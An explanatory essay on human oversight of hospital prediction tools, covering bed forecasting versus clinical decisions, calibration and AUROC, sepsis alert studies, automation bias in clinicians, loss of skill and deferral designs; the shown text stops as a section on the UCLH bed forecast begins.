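# Human-in-the-loop design for clinical prediction tools: which decisions stay with clinicians and which go to operational staff

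## Background: one prediction, two kinds of decision

A clinical prediction tool is software that uses patient records to estimate the probability of a future event, such as a patient deteriorating on the ward or being admitted to the hospital, or a future quantity, such as the number of beds needed tonight. Hospitals use these predictions in two ways. In advisory use, a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional) considers the prediction when making a decision about one patient in their care. In operational use, operational staff, who allocate beds, shifts, appointments and transport, use the prediction to plan capacity or workload, usually for many patients together.

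The same prediction can inform a decision about one patient's care and a decision about hospital capacity. Suppose a 74-year-old woman comes into an emergency department short of breath, and at four in the afternoon the tool puts her chance of admission at 70%. The emergency physician treating her has to decide whether she needs a hospital bed or can safely go home. A bed manager uses her prediction, along with those for forty other patients, to decide how many beds to hold for the evening.

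A physician can err by sending home a patient who collapses overnight, or by admitting one who would have done better at home, away from hospital infections. Either mistake affects that patient, and the physician cannot offset it with an opposite mistake about someone else. The bed manager plans for the total number of patients who will need beds. If one patient expected to stay goes home and another expected to go home stays, the total is unchanged and the plan still holds. If the bed manager reserves too few beds, patients wait in the emergency department or go to wards that do not suit their condition, which earlier research links to longer stays, more medical errors and worse long-term outcomes in elderly patients. If the bed manager reserves too many, the hospital postpones planned operations and the beds stand empty. The physician answers to the patient and a professional regulator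 for the judgement about that patient, while the bed manager answers to the hospital's management for how well the beds matched demand.

Bed planners at University College London Hospitals made the same distinction when they worked with researchers on a forecasting tool. King, Farrington and colleagues (2022) explain in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* that planners care less about whether a particular patient will be admitted than about how many patients to plan for. The planners asked for an email four times a day, timed to their own capacity reports, with the expected number of admissions over the next four and eight hours. The software still calculates a probability of admission for each patient in the department and combines these into the forecast.

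The 70% is a prediction that this hospital will admit the woman, which is different from an estimate that admission will do her good. The London models learned from past visits whether the hospital had admitted the patient. The number of consultations with inpatient specialists was among the important signals throughout the visit. Being in the resuscitation area was important for part of the visit, and the number of measurements staff had taken became important later on. These signals reflect what clinicians already think, so they are useful to the bed manager, who wants to know what the clinicians are going to do. The prediction is less useful to the physician, because if it rests partly on the physician's own request for a specialist opinion, it partly repeats what the physician already believed.

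### Who decides what

Authority over admission, discharge, placement and staffing follows a common pattern, with local variations. The emergency physician decides whether to admit or discharge a patient, though in many hospitals an inpatient doctor must also accept the patient or write the admission order. After admission, the doctors responsible for the patient on the ward decide when the patient goes home. Some hospitals let senior nurses discharge patients who meet criteria that a doctor has set in advance. Ward nurses each care for a group of patients during a shift, giving medicines, taking observations and calling a doctor when a patient worsens. They do not ordinarily admit or discharge patients, but they enter much of the data that a prediction tool reads from the record.

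The bed manager chooses the patient's bed but must meet requirements that clinicians set, such as a single room for an infection, a heart monitor or intensive care. The staffing coordinator fills shifts, moves nurses between wards and calls in extra ones. Neither can decide that a patient is well enough to leave, and a physician's decision to admit a patient does not make a bed available. Many bed managers and some staffing coordinators trained as nurses, but they are not clinicians in the sense used above because the patients are not in their care.

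A rule that sends clinical predictions to clinicians and planning predictions to planners has no obvious place for the charge nurse, who runs a ward or department for one shift and does both kinds of work. She decides which nurse takes which patients, tells the bed manager whether the ward can accept another patient, and asks the staffing coordinator for help. She is also a licensed nurse, often with patients of her own, and the other nurses turn to her when someone deteriorates. If she learns at four o'clock that five admissions are likely by eight, she may rearrange the evening's assignments to manage the workload. The same forecast may lead her to move a confused patient out of a side room to free it for a new admission, which affects the confused patient's care.

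### What the percentage means and how to test it

A probability of 70% means the tool predicts that the hospital will admit about 70 of every 100 patients whose records look like this woman's. If she goes home, that doesn't prove the prediction wrong, because about 30 of those patients would be expected to go home. A physician therefore learns very little from one patient's outcome about whether the figure was accurate, and checking it requires outcomes from many patients.

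Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a tool gives 200 patients about a 70% chance of admission and the hospital admits 140 of them, the tool is well calibrated at that level. If the hospital admits only 100, the observed rate is 50%, and a bed manager who relied on the prediction would have held about 20 beds too many for every 100 of these patients.

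The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a tool ranks patients. It is the chance that the tool gives a higher prediction to a random patient who has the event than to a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a hospital admits two patients, whose predictions were 80% and 40%, and sends home three, whose predictions were 50%, 30% and 10%. The admitted patient had the higher prediction in five of the six possible pairings with a patient sent home (the exception is 40% against 50%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

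Halving all five predictions would leave their order and the AUROC unchanged, but a bed manager working from the halved figures would hold roughly half the beds needed. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a tool is fit for planning. It is also incomplete evidence for a physician, who may find a good ranking useful when choosing whom to see first but needs an accurate percentage when weighing the risk of sending someone home.

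For this reason, King and colleagues gave most weight to log loss, a score that penalises a probability more heavily the further it lies from what happened. They trained twelve models, each for patients who had spent a different length of time in the department. On visits from the 97 days to 18 March 2020, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.90 and was highest for patients 90 to 180 minutes into their visit, a group that would include the woman with the 70% probability. Calibration was good except in the last two models, which covered the few patients still in the department after eight hours. For models built on visits from the pandemic, the AUROC ranged more widely, from 0.68 to 0.90. Even within one hospital, the tool's accuracy depends on how long the patient has been in the department and which months the test data come from.

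### In, on and out of the loop

Some software acts on a prediction by assigning a bed, booking an appointment or sending a message. Three common labels describe a person's role in such actions. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each action before it takes effect, for example when the software proposes a bed and the bed manager has to accept it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, for example when the software assigns beds and the bed manager follows on a screen and reverses assignments that look wrong. A human is out of the loop when nobody stands ready to approve or stop individual actions, though someone may review the results later. A forecast that arrives by email, as in London, takes no action itself, so a person must decide what to do in response.

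Definitions of human oversight vary. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, describe the human in the loop as someone who guides or corrects the output of high- or medium-risk systems in real time. Their human on the loop supervises low-risk systems, such as software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in drug trials and passes the difficult ones to a person. They add a "human in command", who keeps ultimate authority over the system. Choosing the arrangement according to risk is reasonable, but including risk in the definitions leaves no name for a high-risk system that a person only monitors, which a hospital would need. It is better to use the label only for who acts and who approves, and to assess risk separately.

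Describing someone as "in the loop" or "on the loop" does not show whether they can judge an action or change it. A bed manager who must approve sixty placements in an hour, without access to the patients' notes, is in the loop but cannot tell a good placement from a bad one. A ward nurse may see at once that a transfer is unwise, but too late to stop it if the porter has already left with the patient. A charge nurse who is only on the loop, but has few alerts to deal with and a working stop button, may have more real control than either.

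Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge the difficulty. They quote Green's 2022 argument that people cannot perform the oversight that policies ask of them, so a human overseer can lend legitimacy to a faulty system. They also cite Ranisch and colleagues' warning about a "moral crumple zone", in which a clinician or patient takes the blame for a failure that began in opaque software. Park and Newbold (2026), in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, an editorial on nurse staffing, argue that oversight needs somebody with the time and standing to exercise it, and that a hospital should staff for it as it does for other work. They make clear that nobody has yet observed the risks they describe in nursing at scale. But the point about time also applies to simpler tools, since a bed manager who is given an extra approval step in the evening gets no extra time to do it.

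### How many hospitals use these tools

The best national figures come from the United States, where the American Hospital Association surveys hospitals each year about their information technology. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) is the official brief on two of these surveys. Its definition of predictive AI covers both machine learning and older statistical models that produce a risk score or prediction. Use of such models through the electronic health record rose from 66% of hospitals in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and their use for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%.

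Those two pairs of percentages have different denominators. The first pair covers all non-federal acute care hospitals that gave a usable answer, and the second covers only those that already used predictive AI. Park and Newbold quote the two rises side by side without the denominators, so a reader could easily conclude that two thirds of American hospitals schedule with predictive AI. Multiplying the shares shows that about 34% of all hospitals did so in 2023 and 48% in 2024.

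The questions changed in the next survey, from 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 69% of hospitals used any predictive AI and 57% used it inside the electronic health record.

| Survey year | What the hospital reported | Share | Share of which hospitals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Predictive AI through the health record | 66% | All with a usable answer | Chang and colleagues |
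| 2024 | Predictive AI through the health record | 71% | All with a usable answer | Chang and colleagues |
| 2023 | Predictive AI for scheduling | 51% | Users of predictive AI | Chang and colleagues |
| 2024 | Predictive AI for scheduling | 67% | Users of predictive AI | Chang and colleagues |
| 2025 | Predictive AI, inside or outside the health record | 69% | All in the analysis | Richwine and colleagues |
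| 2025 | Predictive AI inside the health record | 57% | All in the analysis | Richwine and colleagues |
| 2025 | AI for scheduling | 53% | All in the analysis | Richwine and colleagues |

The 71% and 57% figures are not directly comparable, so the drop does not show that use declined. The 2024 question also covered apps that staff launch from the health record, while the 2025 form asked separately about tools inside and outside it. Chang and colleagues excluded hospitals that answered "don't know", while Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users, which lowers the later figure. For scheduling, the nearest comparison is between the 48% calculated above and 53% in 2025, which suggests continued growth, though the later question covered every type of AI.

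Adoption is also uneven. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Advisory use is still the more common kind. About nine in ten hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict inpatients' health risks, a share that hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, while its use for scheduling and billing grew quickly.

The surveys are less useful for bed planning than they appear. On the form, "scheduling" means predicting which patients will miss appointments or how much of their reserved operating time surgeons will use. A bed forecast would fit most naturally under "other operational process optimization", which Chang and colleagues left out of their chart because hospitals had interpreted it in too many ways. The questions on predictive AI also don't cover who receives a prediction or whether anyone must approve what follows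 from it. In 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI reported that they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data. But the form's examples of accuracy are sensitivity and specificity, the shares of patients with and without the event whom a tool classifies correctly. A hospital could therefore truthfully report an evaluation without having checked calibration, which bed managers depend on.

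The American Hospital Association's latest form (2026) comes a little closer to addressing approval. It adds a line, absent in 2025, about agentic AI that completes tasks autonomously, with a scheduling agent as the example. Park and Newbold define an agentic system as one that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an objective without a person approving each step. By that definition, a hospital that ticks the box has taken the human out of the loop for at least one task, though the tick doesn't show whether anyone monitors that task.

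## How a risk score becomes a clinician's decision, and which errors review catches

Clinicians have to decide how to act on a predicted probability. For example, a physician who learns that a patient has a 15% chance of sepsis still has to decide whether that is high enough to start treatment. Sepsis is a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. According to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, much of the evidence on prediction tools comes from sepsis because early treatment can save lives and hospitals already record how quickly they give antibiotics.

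### The action threshold

Pauker and Kassirer gave the standard method for choosing in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975). Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the condition, and H the net harm of treating one who does not. If p is the probability that the patient has the condition, treatment does more good than harm on average when

pB > (1 − p)H

Solving for p gives the action threshold, the probability above which a clinician should expect treatment to do more good than harm:

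p* = H / (H + B)

If B is nine times H, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Among 100 patients who each have a 10% chance of the condition, ten would gain 9 units each from treatment and ninety would lose 1 unit each, so the gains and losses cancel out.

B and H vary between patients. Suppose a tool gives the 74-year-old woman with shortness of breath a 15% chance of sepsis. Treatment usually means antibiotics and often a large volume of intravenous fluid, which can collect in her lungs if her heart is failing. H might then be 3 instead of 1, which raises her threshold to 3/12, or 25%, so a 15% risk does not justify the full treatment. A 40-year-old man with a healthy heart and the same risk has a threshold of 10%, so the physician should treat him. For a patient with the same risk whose immune system is weak after chemotherapy, B might be 19 and the threshold 5%. No single alert threshold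 is right for all three, because a tool set at 10% flags the woman unnecessarily and one set at 20% misses the other two.

These values are invented, and physicians rarely have exact ones. They judge benefit and harm from what they know of the patient, including what the patient wants. Someone near the end of life may refuse a treatment that most people would accept at the same risk.

The threshold also depends on the action. Examining the patient takes a few minutes and does almost no harm, so it may be worthwhile at a 2% risk. Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and kidney damage, so they need a higher probability. In 1980, Pauker and Kassirer extended the method to include tests, using two thresholds. The clinician neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats at once above the upper one. A sepsis alert that prompts a nurse to examine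 the patient can therefore use a much lower threshold than one that prompts a doctor to prescribe.

All of this requires a probability, but the score on the screen may not be one. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that a score of 60 on the model they tested did not mean a 60% risk. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the same product at four other American health systems. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a physician who moved between those two would have to relearn what a score of 30 meant.

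### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 patients, of whom 50 (5%) have the condition. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. Its specificity is 90%, so it also flags 95 of the 950 patients who don't have the condition. Clinicians receive 135 alerts, of which 40, or about 30%, are correct. This share, called the positive predictive value, falls when the condition is rarer. If only 1% of the patients had it, the same tool would produce 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, so about 7% would be correct.

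A tool with many false alarms can still be worth using. If B is nine times H, treating a patient flagged in error does a ninth as much harm as treating a correctly flagged patient does good. Treating all 135 flagged patients then brings a net gain equal to about 29 correct treatments (40 minus 95/9), while treating all 1,000 patients would bring a net loss equal to about 56. But if B and H are equal, treating everyone the tool flags is worse than treating nobody, because it harms 95 patients and helps only 40. Decision curve analysis repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds.

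The calculation leaves out the clinicians' attention. At five minutes each, 135 alerts take more than 11 hours of work, nearly 8 of them on false alarms. Clinicians who find that seven alerts in ten are wrong begin to answer them late or dismiss them at a glance, which is called alert fatigue. It is partly reasonable to spend less time on warnings that are usually wrong, but clinicians cannot tell in advance which alerts are correct. If the tool flags 40 of 50 sick patients and clinicians act on half of the alerts at random, only 20 of those patients get help because of an alert.

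The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a widely used sepsis model in 2023. It attributes this to workload and fatigue as well as to the model. Some of the unacknowledged alerts may also have been for patients whose doctors were already treating them.

### What the sepsis studies found

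That model comes from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, which released the first version in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis, or 67%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so alerts could have sped up treatment in at most about 7% of sepsis cases.

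This was one hospital system, but others had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the model. Almost all the variation between sites reflected real differences between them, so the average is a poor predictor of the model's performance at any one hospital.

Part of the problem was that the first version used antibiotics among its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun to treat an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports a figure of 87% for how well the model identified high-risk patients. The figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. As with the London admission forecasts, such a score partly reflects what the doctor consulting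 it already suspects.

A more hopeful result came from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged at five hospitals. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment, a relative reduction of 18.7%, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did. But patients were not randomly assigned to faster or slower responses, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. Clinicians may respond faster when a patient is obviously ill or the ward has enough staff, and both affect survival regardless of the alert. The same review describes a before-and-after study of another sepsis model that found a 17% relative reduction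 in mortality. That design avoids comparing fast responders with slow ones, but other changes in care over the same period could explain part of the difference.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its model, which hospitals adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied it in live use. Dutta and colleagues ran it at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, without showing the scores to clinicians.

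| Year | Study | Version and setting | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Wong and colleagues | First, one system | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| 2026 | Wong and colleagues | Second, four systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13% to 26% |
| 2026 | Dutta and colleagues | Second, one group of nine hospitals | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

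In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, which covered 227,091 hospital visits, the second version outperformed the first at every site and every threshold. At the University of Michigan, it caught 60% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% in the 2021 study, but the share of flagged patients who had sepsis was almost unchanged at 13%. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the later one included emergency visits.

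The AUROC also overstates how useful the tool is to a ward doctor. About two thirds of the visits at Mass General Brigham were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Most of them never had sepsis and were easy to rank below the sickest patients. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common early step when someone suspects sepsis.

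The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a nurse may get several alerts for one patient, but the percentages in the table count each hospital visit only once. When Wong and colleagues counted each high score separately, clinicians would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 of them to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a similar gap for the same model. Its AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers judged each patient once and 0.62 when they judged each prediction, and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%. A hospital can suppress repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

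Neither of the 2026 multi-hospital studies measured whether patients did better. The randomised evidence on treatment is modest. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention in Emergency Care* (2025) describes a Thai trial in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomised emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland to usual care or to care in which the sepsis warning also reached a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours under usual care. This result suggests that even a weak model can speed up treatment if the warning reaches somebody who can act on it.

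### Errors that never reach the reviewer

A clinician who responds to alerts reviews only the patients whom the tool has flagged. Hospitals often describe her as the safeguard against the tool's mistakes, but her review of alerts can catch only false alarms. In the example with 1,000 patients, she can reject the 95 false alarms, but no alert prompts her to look at the 10 sick patients whom the tool missed. In the 2021 Michigan study, the tool missed 1,709 sick patients. A doctor or nurse may well recognise such patients through the ordinary work of examining them, without any help from the review of alerts.

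Some patients have no usable score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has not yet had a complete blood count, because the scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria in that first hour, before a blood count was available. A blank field in the record may reassure a hurried clinician, although it only means that the model lacks data.

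Mistakes that affect a whole group of patients are also hard to see from the bedside. If a tool gives older women a risk of 20% when their true risk is 30%, each score looks plausible, and no single outcome proves it wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, where someone examines many outputs over days or weeks and can have the system retrained. Dutta and colleagues did a systemic check when they calculated the model's accuracy for each week of their study and found no decline. A ward doctor has neither the data nor the time to do this, so a hospital that relies only on her review has nobody checking for errors across groups of patients.

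The bedside clinician is left to catch wrong predictions about her own patients. Several experiments have tested how often clinicians catch these errors.

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to estimate how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause in written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without help they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also built models with a deliberate bias, one of which rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Half of the participants also saw explanations, which were images highlighting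 the parts of the chest X-ray behind the prediction. With explanations the loss was 9.1 points, and the difference between the two losses was small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment tested a common argument for explanations, that a clinician who can see why a model reached its answer will notice when the reason is bad. US rules on clinical software draw on a similar idea, since one criterion is whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The images gave little protection, possibly because they showed which areas the model had used but left the clinician to work out that the patient's age had driven the result.

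Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision, was even stronger in a study of mammograms. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced, from 82.3% to 45.5%. They still misrated over half of the mammograms that had wrong suggestions, though they might have misrated some of these without the suggestions.

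Training in AI does not remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of physicians already trained in using AI. A large language model is software that generates text, such as a suggested diagnosis with its reasoning. Physicians who could consult error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on written cases, while those who received some suggestions with deliberate errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference among 44 physicians was 14 percentage points. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group each physician was in.

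Smaller and less direct studies have similar findings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging* (2026) describes a randomised simulation in which 20 residents judged written cases. The more senior residents were much less susceptible to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the researchers warn that results from so small a sample may not generalise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly raised accuracy and wrong advice lowered it below their unaided level. Because the same willingness to follow advice produces both the gains and the losses, whether a tool helps overall depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

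None of these experiments observed real care. The participants could not examine a patient, ask a colleague or repeat a blood test, and they knew that nobody would come to harm. The researchers also planted far more errors than most hospitals would tolerate; in the second part of the mammogram study, 30% of suggestions were wrong. In daily work, clinicians who saw so many wrong suggestions would probably learn to distrust the tool. If errors were rarer, clinicians might miss a larger share of them, because rare errors are harder to stay alert for.

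There is less evidence from real clinics, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which some specialists saw patients with the help of a chatbot. An analysis of the physicians' notes could barely distinguish patients who had used the chatbot from those who had not, which suggests that physicians did not copy the chatbot's text wholesale. The analysis does not show what physicians did on the few occasions when the chatbot was wrong, which is when automation bias would matter.

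Clinicians' accounts of their decisions are a poor substitute for observation. Most of the trainee general practitioners interviewed for the German study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* insisted that the decision remained theirs, and one ruled out ever simply adopting an answer from AI. Three nevertheless described a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced. The participants in the experiments might well also have insisted that their decisions were their own.

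### Loss of skill

Review also depends on skills that clinicians may lose when they work with a tool every day. Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation leaves people to handle unusual failures while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them.

The most direct medical evidence concerns colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations of real patients that experienced specialists performed without the software, before and after its introduction. The share in which the specialists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of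 648.

The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. Watching a screen for growths is different from weighing a risk score, and a sepsis alert does not stop a nurse from taking observations or a doctor from examining the patient. Staff are more likely to lose skill if they come to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well, because they then get less practice at recognising sepsis themselves. The colonoscopy result makes this possible loss of skill worth measuring, for example by checking how quickly staff recognise sepsis when the system is down.

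### What clinicians know that the record lacks

The experiments arguably underestimate the value of review, because participants reading a written case have at most the same facts as the software, while a clinician on a ward often has more. For example, a tool may flag a man for sepsis because his heart rate and breathing are fast. His nurse knows that he has just climbed back into bed after a walk with the physiotherapist, so she takes the readings again ten minutes later. Another patient has a low score, but her daughter tells the clinician that she has been confused since breakfast, which nobody has entered in the record. The clinicians can correct the false alarm and catch the missed case because they have information that the tool lacks.

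Experience with TREWS fits this account. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, found that a doctor or other senior clinician evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those. The clinicians were evidently willing to reject the system's advice, but the percentages do not show how many rejections were correct. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used the system at a community hospital and saw it as support for their own diagnosis rather than a replacement for their judgement. Wong and colleagues recommend bedside checks by nurses and short team meetings to separate true alerts from false ones. Some hospitals have a nurse team screen alerts before a doctor sees them.

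Extra knowledge matters because adding a person does not by itself improve a decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. A person who is less accurate than the AI overall has to know which of its answers to change, and that is difficult without extra information.

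*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI from Population Statistics to Individual Care* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a large language model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group with conventional resources. The physicians knew only what was in the text, so they had no information that the model lacked. The result is a reason to doubt that review always helps, but it provides little evidence about physicians who have just examined the patient.

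Even a doctor who has more information about the patient than the model used can be wrong to override an alert. The doctor may reject a correct alert because the patient "looks fine" or because of a recent false alarm. To find out which overrides help, a hospital has to record the reason for each one and compare it with what happened to the patient. The reasons need to be specific enough to check later, such as "heart rate normal on repeat" rather than "clinical judgement".

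### Ways to improve review

One proposal is that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the score, so that they have something to compare it with. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The method would suit a single decision, such as whether to admit a patient from the emergency department, but would not work for a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

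Showing a model's uncertainty should help a clinician decide when to look more closely. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people followed advice more selectively when they saw how confident the model was. But the participants' final decisions did not become more accurate, perhaps because they knew too little beyond what the model knew. They were predicting strangers' incomes, and a clinician at the bedside is more likely to have useful information that the model lacks.

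*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2026) describes a plan to enrol 50 physicians in a trial. The physicians see the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Because they receive both together, the trial cannot separate their effects. The confidence signal also has to be accurate, since a wrong answer marked in green could be more persuasive than one with no colour.

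Explanations of AI predictions have helped less than their supporters hoped. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans, accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with an AI prediction, according to the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. Adding a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant. For a tool that uses patient records, a list of the values behind the score may be more practical, because a nurse who sees that a heart rate of 140 caused the alert can measure it again.

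Another approach is deferral, in which the software handles the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a person. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) developed a method that learns from past cases whether to rely on an AI's reading or a clinician's. In a test on stored British mammograms, which did not affect any patient's care, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers, missed the same number of cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%.

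MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, tested a related arrangement in which software sorted mammograms by risk instead of by its own uncertainty. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, with 44% less reading work. The trial supports directing human effort to selected cases, but not leaving the rest to software alone, since a radiologist still read every image.

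Deferral works only if someone receives the case. Epic advises disregarding early scores without a blood count because the model is unreliable at that point, but disregarding a score does not send anyone to the patient. A hospital could put these patients on a list for a nurse to assess in person. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of transfer "handover" and note that the person taking over needs to understand the situation well enough to do so safely.

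Finally, review takes time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The study did not measure whether this focused approach caught more errors, and grading is very different from medicine, but the pace is somewhat like that of a nurse working through a long list of alerts.

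More time may not prevent automation bias, however. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without time pressure. In 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Extra time is most useful when a clinician can use it to get new information, such as by examining the patient again or repeating a measurement. A clinician who only looks at the same screen for longer may reach the same wrong answer with more confidence.

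## How patient probabilities become a bed forecast

A bed manager plans for totals, so errors in predictions about individual patients can cancel out, but some errors push every prediction in the same direction and add up. The forecasting tool at University College London Hospitals (UCLH) is a useful example of both because its developers have published each step of the calculation and much of the code.

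### What the bed planners asked for and received

UCL Clinical Operational Research Unit's *1. Introducing our users*, a guide by the data scientist Zella King, describes how bed managers at UCLH work. Three times a day they hold an online "flow huddle" with emergency and ward staff to compare the patients coming in with those likely to leave. They usually assumed that today would bring as many emergency admissions as yesterday. If 50 patients came in yesterday, they might plan for 50 today, without knowing whether 46 or 54 was just as likely.

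The hospital's existing estimates ran only to midnight, so they were little help to someone planning a night shift at ten in the evening. The bed managers therefore asked for a forecast period that moves forward with the clock. They also wanted an indication of uncertainty and separate figures for each specialty, because a shortage on surgical wards calls for different action from a shortage on medical wards.

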